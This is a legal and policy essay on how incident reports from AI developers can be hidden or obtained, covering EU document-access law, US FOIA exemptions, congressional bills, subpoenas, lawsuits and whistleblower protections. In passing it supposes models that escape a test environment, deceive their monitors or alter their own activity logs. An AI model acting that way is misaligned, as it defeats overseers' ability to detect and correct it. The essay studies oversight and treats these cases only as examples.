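The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for documents, and can extend this once. If it refuses or does not reply, the requester can ask it to reconsider (a "confirmatory application"). The requester can go to court or to the European Ombudsman only after taking this step. The right of access covers any document the Commission holds, including the AI Office's assessments and emails, although a separate exception protects internal deliberations if disclosure would seriously harm them.

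The Commission's ground for refusal matters because if releasing a document would undermine public security, the Commission must withhold it, however much the public would gain from reading it. This rule might well cover an account of how a model escaped from a secure test environment. Courts give officials wide discretion over such refusals. In *Sison v Council* (2007), a Filipino communist leader sought the documents behind his placement on an EU terrorism list. The Court of Justice held that judges should check only whether the institution had followed the procedure, given reasons, got the facts right, and avoided obvious error or misuse of its powers. The Council did not even have to name the countries that had supplied the documents.

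Even if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, the Commission must release a document when there is an overriding public interest in doing so. The same rule applies to the exception that protects investigations. A requester could argue that people need to know whether a model they use every day has endangered lives. A specific argument helps, because the courts have not accepted general appeals to transparency.

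An official who wanted to hide an embarrassing report would therefore do better to cite public security than trade secrets. But the harm from disclosure must be reasonably foreseeable, and the Commission must release any part of a document that no exception covers. It would struggle to show, for example, that releasing the filing date of a year-old report threatened public security. Exceptions also last only as long as the content justifies them, normally for 30 years at most, whereas California's exemption has no end date.

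### General presumptions of confidentiality

The Commission normally has to examine each document that someone requests. For some classes of document, the EU courts let it presume that disclosure would cause harm and refuse without an individual assessment. The requester can still try to show that the presumption doesn't cover a particular document, or that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, but that is difficult without having seen the document.

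The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), in which a German glassmaker wanted documents from an investigation into state subsidies. The rules for those investigations gave the company no right to see the file, and a public-records request would have let it avoid that restriction. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court extended this approach to cartel investigations, accepting that releasing the file could be presumed to harm both the companies' commercial interests and the purpose of the investigation.

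*PTC Therapeutics v European Medicines Agency* (2020) is more helpful to requesters. The agency had decided to release most of a company's report on a drug trial, and the company argued that the whole report was presumptively confidential. The Court held that an agency may apply such a presumption but doesn't have to, and that a company objecting to disclosure must explain how releasing specific passages would harm it. So even if a presumption covered incident reports, the AI Office could examine a report and release parts of it.

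The Commission has a good argument that the courts should let it presume AI filings are confidential while it is investigating the incident, since the report is then part of an investigation file, much as in the cartel case. The argument is weaker if the Commission never opened an investigation. A company submits an Article 55 report because the law requires it, as with the drug-trial report, and not because officials suspect wrongdoing. If officials had suppressed the report, the Commission would have trouble claiming that disclosure would harm an investigation, though it could still say that it was monitoring the company.

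A dispute over X, the social media platform, suggests how the Commission would respond. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. In September 2023 a journalist requested X's first assessment. The Commission refused, and later cited a general presumption that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's investigation of the platform. In her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that this was maladministration. The Commission rejected her recommendation that it examine the document itself. It replied that it could not assess which parts were commercially sensitive, and that the interest in checking whether X obeyed the law was private.

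Anjinho's main argument would not help someone seeking an AI incident report, because it relied on a DSA rule that platforms must publish their assessments, with redactions. The AI Act has no such rule for incident reports. Her other points apply better to incident reports. She argued that companies have to report whether or not they trust the Commission to keep secrets, so disclosure is unlikely to end their cooperation. She also found a growing public interest in timely information about the risks of platforms, partly because new AI tools are developing so fast.

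In 2024 the Commission also withheld Wikipedia's risk assessments, citing commercial interests even though a nonprofit runs the site, according to the appeal in *Wikipedia DSA risk assessment*. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* argues that the Commission extends presumptions of confidentiality by analogy to cases that courts have not approved. If the Commission treats AI filings the same way, it will refuse most requesters, who will then have to decide whether to spend years contesting the refusal.

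### Courts, the Ombudsman and Parliament

A requester has two months to challenge a final refusal in the EU's General Court. The judges can order the Commission to give them the document, and they can read it without showing it to the requester. If they annul the refusal, the Commission must decide again, and may find another ground for withholding the document.

Such a case is about secrecy, not about whether the AI Office responded properly to a danger. The EU treaties give individuals little scope to sue an institution for failing to act, unless it owed them a decision. Parliament can sue more easily, but it would have to identify a legal duty to act, and Article 55 does not give the AI Office one.

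The Ombudsman can investigate inaction as well as secrecy. Any EU citizen or resident can complain to her about maladministration, and she can open inquiries on her own initiative. Her office can inspect documents that the public cannot see, as it did with X's assessment. A complaint that the AI Office had ignored an alarming report could lead someone outside the Commission to read the file. This is probably the most useful check in EU law for a buried report, but it is slow. The inquiry into X's assessment took 19 months. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act, and somebody has to suspect a problem before she has a reason to investigate.

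Members of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission. A member could ask how many serious incident reports the AI Office has received, and how many led to a request for information or a formal case. It would be hard to argue that these totals contained a trade secret, and they would show whether reports were accumulating without a response.

A quarter of Parliament's members can also request a committee of inquiry into alleged maladministration. Parliament set one up in December 2015, after American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The committee found that the Commission had failed to follow up on evidence, some of it from its own research centre, that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. That evidence had been available for years before the scandal prompted Parliament to investigate.

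## What happens when the federal government holds the report?

Federal officials mostly learn about dangers in AI models because the companies choose to tell them. Unlike the laws in California, New York and Illinois, the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has no blanket exemption for such reports. To withhold a document or part of one, an agency has to fit it into one of FOIA's nine exemptions, and a judge can check the agency's reasoning. But some exemptions are broad, and officials can use several at once. In 2026 the government kept one set of alarming findings from the public for months.

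### Exemption 4 and *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. For decades the courts read "confidential" fairly narrowly. Under *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), an agency generally had to show that releasing the information would cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in the future.

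The federal appeals court in Washington relaxed this test for voluntary reports in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). A nuclear industry body gave the regulator its reports on safety problems at power plants, on condition that it not publish them. A campaign group then requested them. The court let the regulator withhold anything of a kind that the industry body would not normally release to the public, partly because the body might otherwise stop sharing its reports. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI developer's voluntary safety report.

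The Supreme Court went further in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps. A trial judge found that releasing the figures would not cause substantial competitive harm and ordered their release. The department accepted the ruling, but a grocers' trade association took the case to the Supreme Court. The Court rejected the harm test because FOIA's text doesn't mention it. The majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. Three justices would still have required genuine harm to the company's business.

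A developer that gives an agency an incident report under a promise of confidentiality will usually meet this test without having to show that a competitor would gain anything from the report.

A requester still has some arguments for disclosure. The information has to be commercial, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held, in a case about suppliers of an execution drug, that bad consequences for a company's business don't make information commercial. A report that a model deceived its monitors might embarrass the developer without being commercial, although a court could decide that a product's failures are commercial by definition. Congress also amended FOIA in 2016 so that an agency can withhold information only if it foresees actual harm from the release or another law forbids the release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York took this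 to mean harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the old test. An agency might struggle to show that releasing the date of a two-year-old incident would cause that kind of harm.

Exemption 4 doesn't cover what officials write themselves, unless it would reveal the company's information. Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold the advice officials gave before a decision, but generally not the decision itself. Someone who suspects that an agency buried a report should therefore ask for the decision. A reply that no such record exists is also informative.

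### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold documents but don't require it to, so FOIA alone wouldn't stop an official from releasing a report they thought the public should see. The Trade Secrets Act removes most of that discretion by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal. Courts have held that the Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4, and it applies whether or not the company volunteered the information.

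Prosecutions are rare, but the threat of one makes officials cautious. An agency must also normally notify a company before releasing its information, and the company can sue to stop the release. An official who publishes a warning about a model therefore risks a criminal charge and a lawsuit, but neither law penalizes withholding the warning.

### Secrecy by statute and by classification

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute makes secret. If Congress passed that statute after October 2009, it has to cite Exemption 3 explicitly. Which statute applies to a developer's report depends on who holds it:

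- The National Security Agency (NSA) can rely on a 1959 law that protects any information about its activities.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a law covering material from its investigations, including what companies volunteer to avoid a formal demand.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can protect information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer, if they mark it properly.
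- The Commerce Department has no equivalent for an ordinary voluntary report. If it tests a model under a formal research agreement, it can keep commercially sensitive results secret for up to five years.

So a company that wanted secrecy would do better to report to the NSA than to Commerce.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information about cryptology, scientific matters related to national security, and weaknesses in important systems, if releasing it could damage national security. The government must own or control the information, so officials can classify their own analysis of a developer's report but ordinarily can't classify what the developer's staff found on their own computers. The order also forbids classifying a report to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but judges usually defer to officials about what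 would harm national security. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that it has a document if the answer would itself reveal a secret.

All of these rules can cover a voluntary report. They restrict what the public can get, but they generally don't give agencies grounds to refuse requests from Congress.

### What developers give the government now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements that gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. The announcement described the agreements but did not include their text. The institute later published the results of some tests, including those on OpenAI's o1 model.

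Sometimes the company discloses what CAISI found. The public knows about one security flaw in ChatGPT Agent only because OpenAI chose to write about it in September 2025. According to OpenAI, CAISI had discovered a way for an attacker to take over computers that the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews may be less voluntary in practice. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

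If he is right, officials don't approve everything companies show them. But outsiders don't know which models the government blocked or why, so they can't check whether it held every company to the same standard. A developer with friends in the administration might have got a dangerous model approved, and the public would have no rejected model to compare it with.

Trump also announced a self-regulatory framework for developers in autumn 2026. Self-regulation doesn't by itself give the government any documents. Any documents a developer did submit under such a framework would count as voluntary submissions, and Exemption 4 would cover most of them.

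In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He announced it a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The task force began work in mid-October with a charter and a 120-day clock, and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

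A task force can't create a legal duty to report just by demanding reports. Unless it publishes the reports, or at least a count of them, outsiders won't know whether developers complied. The task force might be exempt from FOIA, which excludes White House bodies that only advise the president. A requester would have a better chance of getting copies held by the FTC or Clayton's own office, though both have their own secrecy statutes.

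### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the reports would go to both federal and state regulators. In July the two introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections.

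Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), developers would send incident reports and internal-use risk summaries to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to review all of them, whereas California's officials can lawfully leave the summaries unread. Developers would also have to send the Under Secretary unredacted copies of any document they published with redactions.

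State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the incident reports and summaries, and could sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. This would be a strong protection against collusion, because if 20 attorneys general from both parties opted in, any one of them could scrutinize a developer even if a federal official was friendly to it.

The bill would create one new FOIA exemption, in section 5(r), for independent evaluators' assessments of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The exemption doesn't mention incident reports or internal-use risk summaries. Only federal staff with a specific need to know could open those, but a journalist could still request them under FOIA, and Commerce would have to justify each deletion under Exemption 4 or another existing exemption. In that respect the bill is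 more open than California's law.

The new exemption may also have a drafting problem. A statute passed after 2009 must cite Exemption 3, section 552(b)(3), to keep records exempt from FOIA, but this one exempts the assessments from section 552 as a whole without citing Exemption 3. By contrast, an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) about information that companies give to antitrust authorities cites section 552(b)(3) and requires officials to withhold the information "without discretion". A requester could argue that section 5(r) fails, but a court might well answer that Congress plainly meant to keep the assessments secret.

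A further exception would apply to model reports. A developer that deploys a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons could send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publishing it until the model's first ordinary release. So the public might never read about the risks of a model built only for an intelligence agency.

Starting in 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president a yearly aggregated report on incidents. Like California's report, it wouldn't have to describe what officials did in response.

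Congress would learn much more when the government acted. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Four congressional committees would receive the order and the reasons for it within three days. The public would eventually see a redacted version of any final order.

The committees would receive nothing if the Secretary did not act. An evaluator that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to answer, give reasons, or tell Congress that the referral exists. State attorneys general who had opted in appear to be entitled to a copy, so one of them could ask why nothing had happened. A simple amendment would deal with the rest of the problem by requiring the Secretary to notify the same committees after declining to act on a referral.

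Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to TNW, the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Court proceedings leave a record, which parties usually have to ask a judge to seal. But, as with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, there would be no such record if officials decided not to act.

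The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Cal OES and its counterparts would no longer receive reports under those laws, and the state attorneys general who opted in would be the main check outside the federal government.

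### How the state laws already give way

Even without a federal law, state law leaves room for federal secrecy. The definition of catastrophic risk in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If the military used a company's model in a lawful cyber operation that caused a billion dollars of damage abroad, the developer probably wouldn't have to report that damage to Cal OES. The exclusion wouldn't apply to an unlawful operation, but a developer that knew little about a classified operation might not be able to tell whether it was lawful. A developer would still have to report a loss of control that killed someone, because that part of the law doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

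SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This is reasonable, since a company can't describe an incident on a classified network to state officials who lack clearance. But the company and the agency write the contract themselves. If they agree that the company will tell nobody else about incidents, they may create the conflict that releases it from its duty to report them to California, and Cal OES might never learn that the clause exists. A court could limit the exemption by requiring a genuine federal reason for the secrecy, but someone would first have to bring a case.

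A state without such a clause would face much the same limit. Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, so a state can't force a company to hand over classified information. New York's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and a dispute there over a classified incident would probably end the same way.

Finally, Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent, but it doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer can notify Cal OES once and then report only to the federal government. Failing to meet the federal standard would still violate SB 53, but California would have trouble noticing because it wouldn't receive the filings. Its yearly aggregated report would also shrink. New York handles this better by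 requiring developers that use the federal route to send the state a copy of their filings.

### The cryptography episode

In December 2026 the public got an unusual look at what happens when developers report bad news to the federal government. While testing unreleased models over the preceding months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to VandeHei, the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The conversations had been going on since the summer.

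The state laws probably didn't require any of this to reach Cal OES. A weakness that researchers find in a test isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone. At most it might have appeared in an internal-use risk summary.

On December 2, three federal bodies, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum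 cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to remove, some of them common on websites.

The next day the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating with the agency. The request was already weeks old, and at first neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed.

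Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, responded to the news on December 4 in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly while people need time to prepare a fix. She opposes slowing the research because no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials worried instead that China might steal the companies' work. A pause would leave less to steal, but it wouldn't stop Chinese researchers from finding the same weaknesses themselves. Whether theft or independent discovery is the greater danger depends on how far behind those researchers are, and the public has little information about that.

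Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards. They moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027, from several years away. They cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research but didn't mention the NSA's request. They declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

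By the end of that week, outsiders knew which two companies had found weaknesses, roughly how worried officials were, and how to respond, but not which algorithms were weak. There is a good case for withholding the algorithms' names, since naming one shows attackers where to look.

Withholding every date is harder to justify. Without knowing when the companies found the weaknesses and when they told the government, outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported promptly or how long officials waited before warning everyone else. Giving only the month of each event would be enough to show the delays without revealing day by day how the discoveries unfolded, which might help a competitor or a spy.

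The dates matter more because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have benefited from keeping a weakness secret and using it. Its public warning is good evidence that it didn't do that, because foreign governments can read the warning and change their encryption too. According to VandeHei, it even published the warning sooner than the companies expected. The NSA clearly didn't bury these reports, but its silence from the summer until December would have looked the same if it had.

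A FOIA request probably wouldn't have helped. Suppose a journalist heard a rumour in October and asked the NSA for any reports from OpenAI about cryptography. The NSA could have cited the National Security Agency Act of 1959 and refused to confirm or deny that it had any. CAISI might have had similar reports, but it could have withheld them as confidential business information or sent the request to the NSA to check for classified material. The public learned about the weaknesses because the NSA decided to issue a warning, and about the pause because someone talked to a reporter.

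## Which legislators, courts and insiders can still see a withheld report?

Legislative committees, auditors and judges can demand documents under powers that don't depend on public-records laws. SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act, and section 5 of AGORA's copy says that SB 53's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A committee chair or an injured person's lawyer may therefore be able to get a report that journalists can't, if they have a reason to look for it.

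### State legislatures

In California, the chair of a legislative committee can subpoena documents from Cal OES or the developer, usually with the approval of the chamber's rules committee. The Legislature can hold either in contempt for refusing. In 2001 a state Senate committee investigating electricity prices voted to hold Enron in contempt for withholding documents.

The committee could demand every incident report that Cal OES received in 2026, with a record of what staff did about each one, without knowing that any particular report existed. It could also demand the internal-use risk summaries, though Cal OES might object that only staff with a need to know may read them. The two sides would probably agree to let a few members read the files in a closed room.

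The main obstacle is political, because committee chairs usually belong to the majority party, and Democrats have controlled both chambers and the governor's office since 2011. A minority member can question Cal OES but can't force it to answer.

New York legislators had a similar problem during the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2020 they asked Governor Andrew Cuomo's health department how many nursing-home residents had died in hospitals, and they waited about six months for full figures. Committees could have subpoenaed the numbers, but Cuomo's own party controlled both chambers. The department released the figures in early 2021, after the state's attorney general reported an undercount and a judge ordered the department to answer a think tank's public-records request. Under the RAISE Act, the department could have refused that request if the records had been AI incident reports.

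### Congress

FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress. Under section 552(d), the statute "is not authority to withhold information from Congress", so the Commerce Department can't cite Exemption 4 to refuse a committee's request for a developer's report. The Justice Department reads this rule as covering each chamber and its committees, which normally act through their chairs. On that reading, a single member who requests the report has the same right to it as a journalist.

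Democrats take over the majority, and with it control of the committees, in January 2027 (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), so they will be able to subpoena agencies that a Republican president runs. A president's own party sometimes investigates too. In December 2026 members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China, and subpoenas for the company's board looked likely (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but those allegations were already public.

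Members of the minority party can invoke a 1928 law that requires federal agencies to give information to any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, or any five members of the Senate's. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that members could sue to enforce it. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023, after the members had dropped their case, so it remains unsettled whether courts will enforce the law.

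The president can also resist a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, especially over officials' internal advice. The Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute officials for contempt of Congress, doesn't prosecute those who obey the president's claim. A committee can sue instead, but a lawsuit may outlast the danger. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021.

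A committee could avoid much of this by subpoenaing the developer, which can't claim executive privilege. The company's files would show what it told the agency and whether anyone replied.

### Auditors and inspectors general

An auditor can find a buried report without suspecting that one exists. The California State Auditor may examine any state agency's records, including confidential ones. Any legislator can propose an audit, and a joint committee of 14 legislators decides which ones go ahead. A legislator could request an audit of how Cal OES handles the reports it receives under SB 53. The auditor's staff would compare the log of reports received with the files and see which reports nobody had opened. They could then publish the finding that, say, three of eleven reports had gone unread for six months, without describing those reports.

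New York's elected comptroller can also audit state agencies. A 2022 audit found that the health department had understated nursing-home deaths by at least 4,100, but it came a year after the scandal broke. The state's inspector general can investigate DIGIT too, but the governor appoints the inspector general.

These state powers are useful only while states receive the reports. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would have ended state reporting. Representative Trahan has since revised it, and Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main AI bills in Congress would now override stronger state laws.

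Most federal departments have an inspector general who can read nearly all the department's records and subpoena companies. Congress has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which takes requests from a committee's senior minority member as well as its chair. Either could check how CAISI handles developers' warnings.

Inspectors general and auditors both have limits. President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. The defense secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but has to tell Congress. Audits are slow, and someone has to decide what to audit. Cal OES handles billions of dollars in disaster aid, so a portal that receives a few AI reports a year is not an obvious choice.

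### Discovery in a lawsuit

In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents. Suppose an AI model shuts down a hospital's computers, a patient dies, and the family sues the developer for negligence. The family's lawyers can ask for everything the company sent to any government about the incident, whether or not they know it filed a report. They can also subpoena Cal OES for its copy and its notes. California's Public Records Act expressly preserves these rights.

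Cal OES could claim the official-information privilege in section 1040 of California's Evidence Code, which covers information that officials received in confidence. If a statute forbids disclosure, the privilege is absolute. Otherwise, a judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the document in the case. SB 53 lets Cal OES withhold incident reports from the public but doesn't forbid their release, so a judge would probably have to weigh those needs. Cal OES would have a better case for absolute protection of internal-use risk summaries because of the need-to-know rule.

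The judge can read the report privately before deciding. Even if the family loses, someone independent of both the agency and the company will have seen it. The developer might also claim that the report contains trade secrets, but California courts reject that claim if it would help conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

A judge who orders disclosure will often also issue a protective order limiting who may read the documents and how they may use them. The family's lawyers might discover that Cal OES had ignored two earlier warnings about the same model, but be unable to make that public. The public might hear about it at trial, but most lawsuits settle before then.

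Discovery also requires someone with a legal claim. The San Francisco company's model altered its own activity logs but injured nobody, so no one would have a claim to bring.

### The state secrets privilege

The federal government has a stronger defence, the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter.

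The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about a safety report. An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, the daughter of one of the victims found a declassified copy. It gave no details of the secret equipment but described failures in the plane's maintenance.

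A state agency or a company can't claim the state secrets privilege, but the federal government can intervene in a lawsuit between private parties to claim it. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a case against a Boeing subsidiary accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret prisoners, because continuing the case would have risked revealing state secrets. If a model injured someone during classified work for the NSA, a suit against the developer could end the same way. The government would find it much harder to justify the claim for an ordinary commercial model.

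### Why is it hard to sue an agency for doing nothing?

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act also creates no private right to sue. California's attorney general does use such powers, and has subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, but nobody can make a prosecutor bring a case. These suits also target developers, even when the agency is at fault for burying a report.

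A Californian could ask a court to order Cal OES to do what SB 53 requires, such as reviewing its incident reports or producing its yearly aggregated report. When a public duty is at stake, California courts often let any citizen bring such a case, even one who hasn't been personally harmed. The court couldn't tell the agency what to conclude or what to do next. The citizen would need some evidence that the review had not happened.

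Victims seeking compensation from Cal OES would face another obstacle. California law shields public agencies from liability for failing to enforce a law, except for certain mandatory duties. A lawyer could argue that the duty to review is one of them, but would have to show that a proper review would have prevented the injury.

Federal agencies have even more protection. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act because it had never approved the drugs for that use. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that such a decision depends on the agency's staff, budget, priorities and chances of success, which the agency knows better than a judge, and that an agency generally isn't coercing anyone when it declines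 to act.

Congress can overcome the presumption by writing a law that limits the agency's discretion. The Court also left open the possibility of reviewing a policy so extreme that the agency had abandoned its legal responsibilities. An understanding that the agency would never act on one company's reports might qualify, but a plaintiff would need evidence of it before suing. Someone suing over a buried report would probably also have no written decision to challenge, whereas the prisoners had a letter of refusal.

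The plaintiff must also show an injury of its own that a court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states could not sue the federal government for arresting too few people under immigration law. Courts might likewise bar state attorneys general from suing a federal office they thought was too lenient with an AI developer.

### Employees of AI companies

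The safety engineer who found the altered logs can report them to California's attorney general, including through an existing whistleblower hotline. SB 53 protects the engineer if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or has violated the law. If the company fires the engineer, they only have to show that the report contributed to the firing. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A court can block the firing while the case continues, and it must consider whether letting the firing stand would discourage other employees from speaking.

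SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to Cal OES, state legislators or the press. They cover disclosures to "a federal authority", but Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as one.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills some of these gaps. It covers all employees and protects reports to government agencies. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis notes that it also protects testimony before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", which should include a legislative committee. But the employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals a violation of law, and the protection doesn't extend to trade secrets. A federal law from 2016 partly offsets the trade-secret exception by shielding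 people from trade-secret claims if they report suspected lawbreaking in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

Neither California law expressly protects an employee who goes to a journalist. Section 1102.5 covers an employee who reports to the authorities that managers have an understanding with officials involving a bribe. But if officials have merely let the company know that they won't cause trouble, the employee may not be able to point to any violation.

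In the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell compared SB 53 with the federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. SB 53's early drafts also covered contractors and board members, until amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them. Winshell tried to find out who had asked for the changes. The state Senate's rules committee released letters from lobbyists and others, but no direct communications with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, citing an exemption that allowed but didn't require it to withhold them.

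Wiener defends SB 53 as a bold step because it protects people who report dangerous practices that aren't illegal. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argues that if too many people qualify for protection, more will misuse it and companies' trade secrets will be at risk. But SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to people inside the company, not publication, and it exempts employee reports from public-records requests, so adding contractors would put few secrets at risk.

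SB 53 protects employees who report a foreseeable catastrophic risk, or a violation such as an unfiled incident report, even if no one has been hurt yet. Winshell's comparison therefore goes too far in listing the Act as giving no protection before harm occurs. But the threshold for catastrophic risk is still very high for an employee who has seen only an early warning.

New York gives employees better protection in some ways, even though the RAISE Act doesn't mention them. Its general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law doesn't require a minimum number of deaths, covers many contractors, and protects disclosures to members of Congress and state legislators. Employees must usually try to raise the problem with their employer first.

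### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a Senate bill that Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who take concerns to a regulator, the police, any member of Congress or a supervisor. A person who won a retaliation case would get the job back with double back pay, and companies couldn't use employment contracts to waive these rights. The bill doesn't list the press as a protected recipient.

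PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows the bill still in committee, with no recorded activity. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Grassley and Coons still need their colleagues to accept the amendment.

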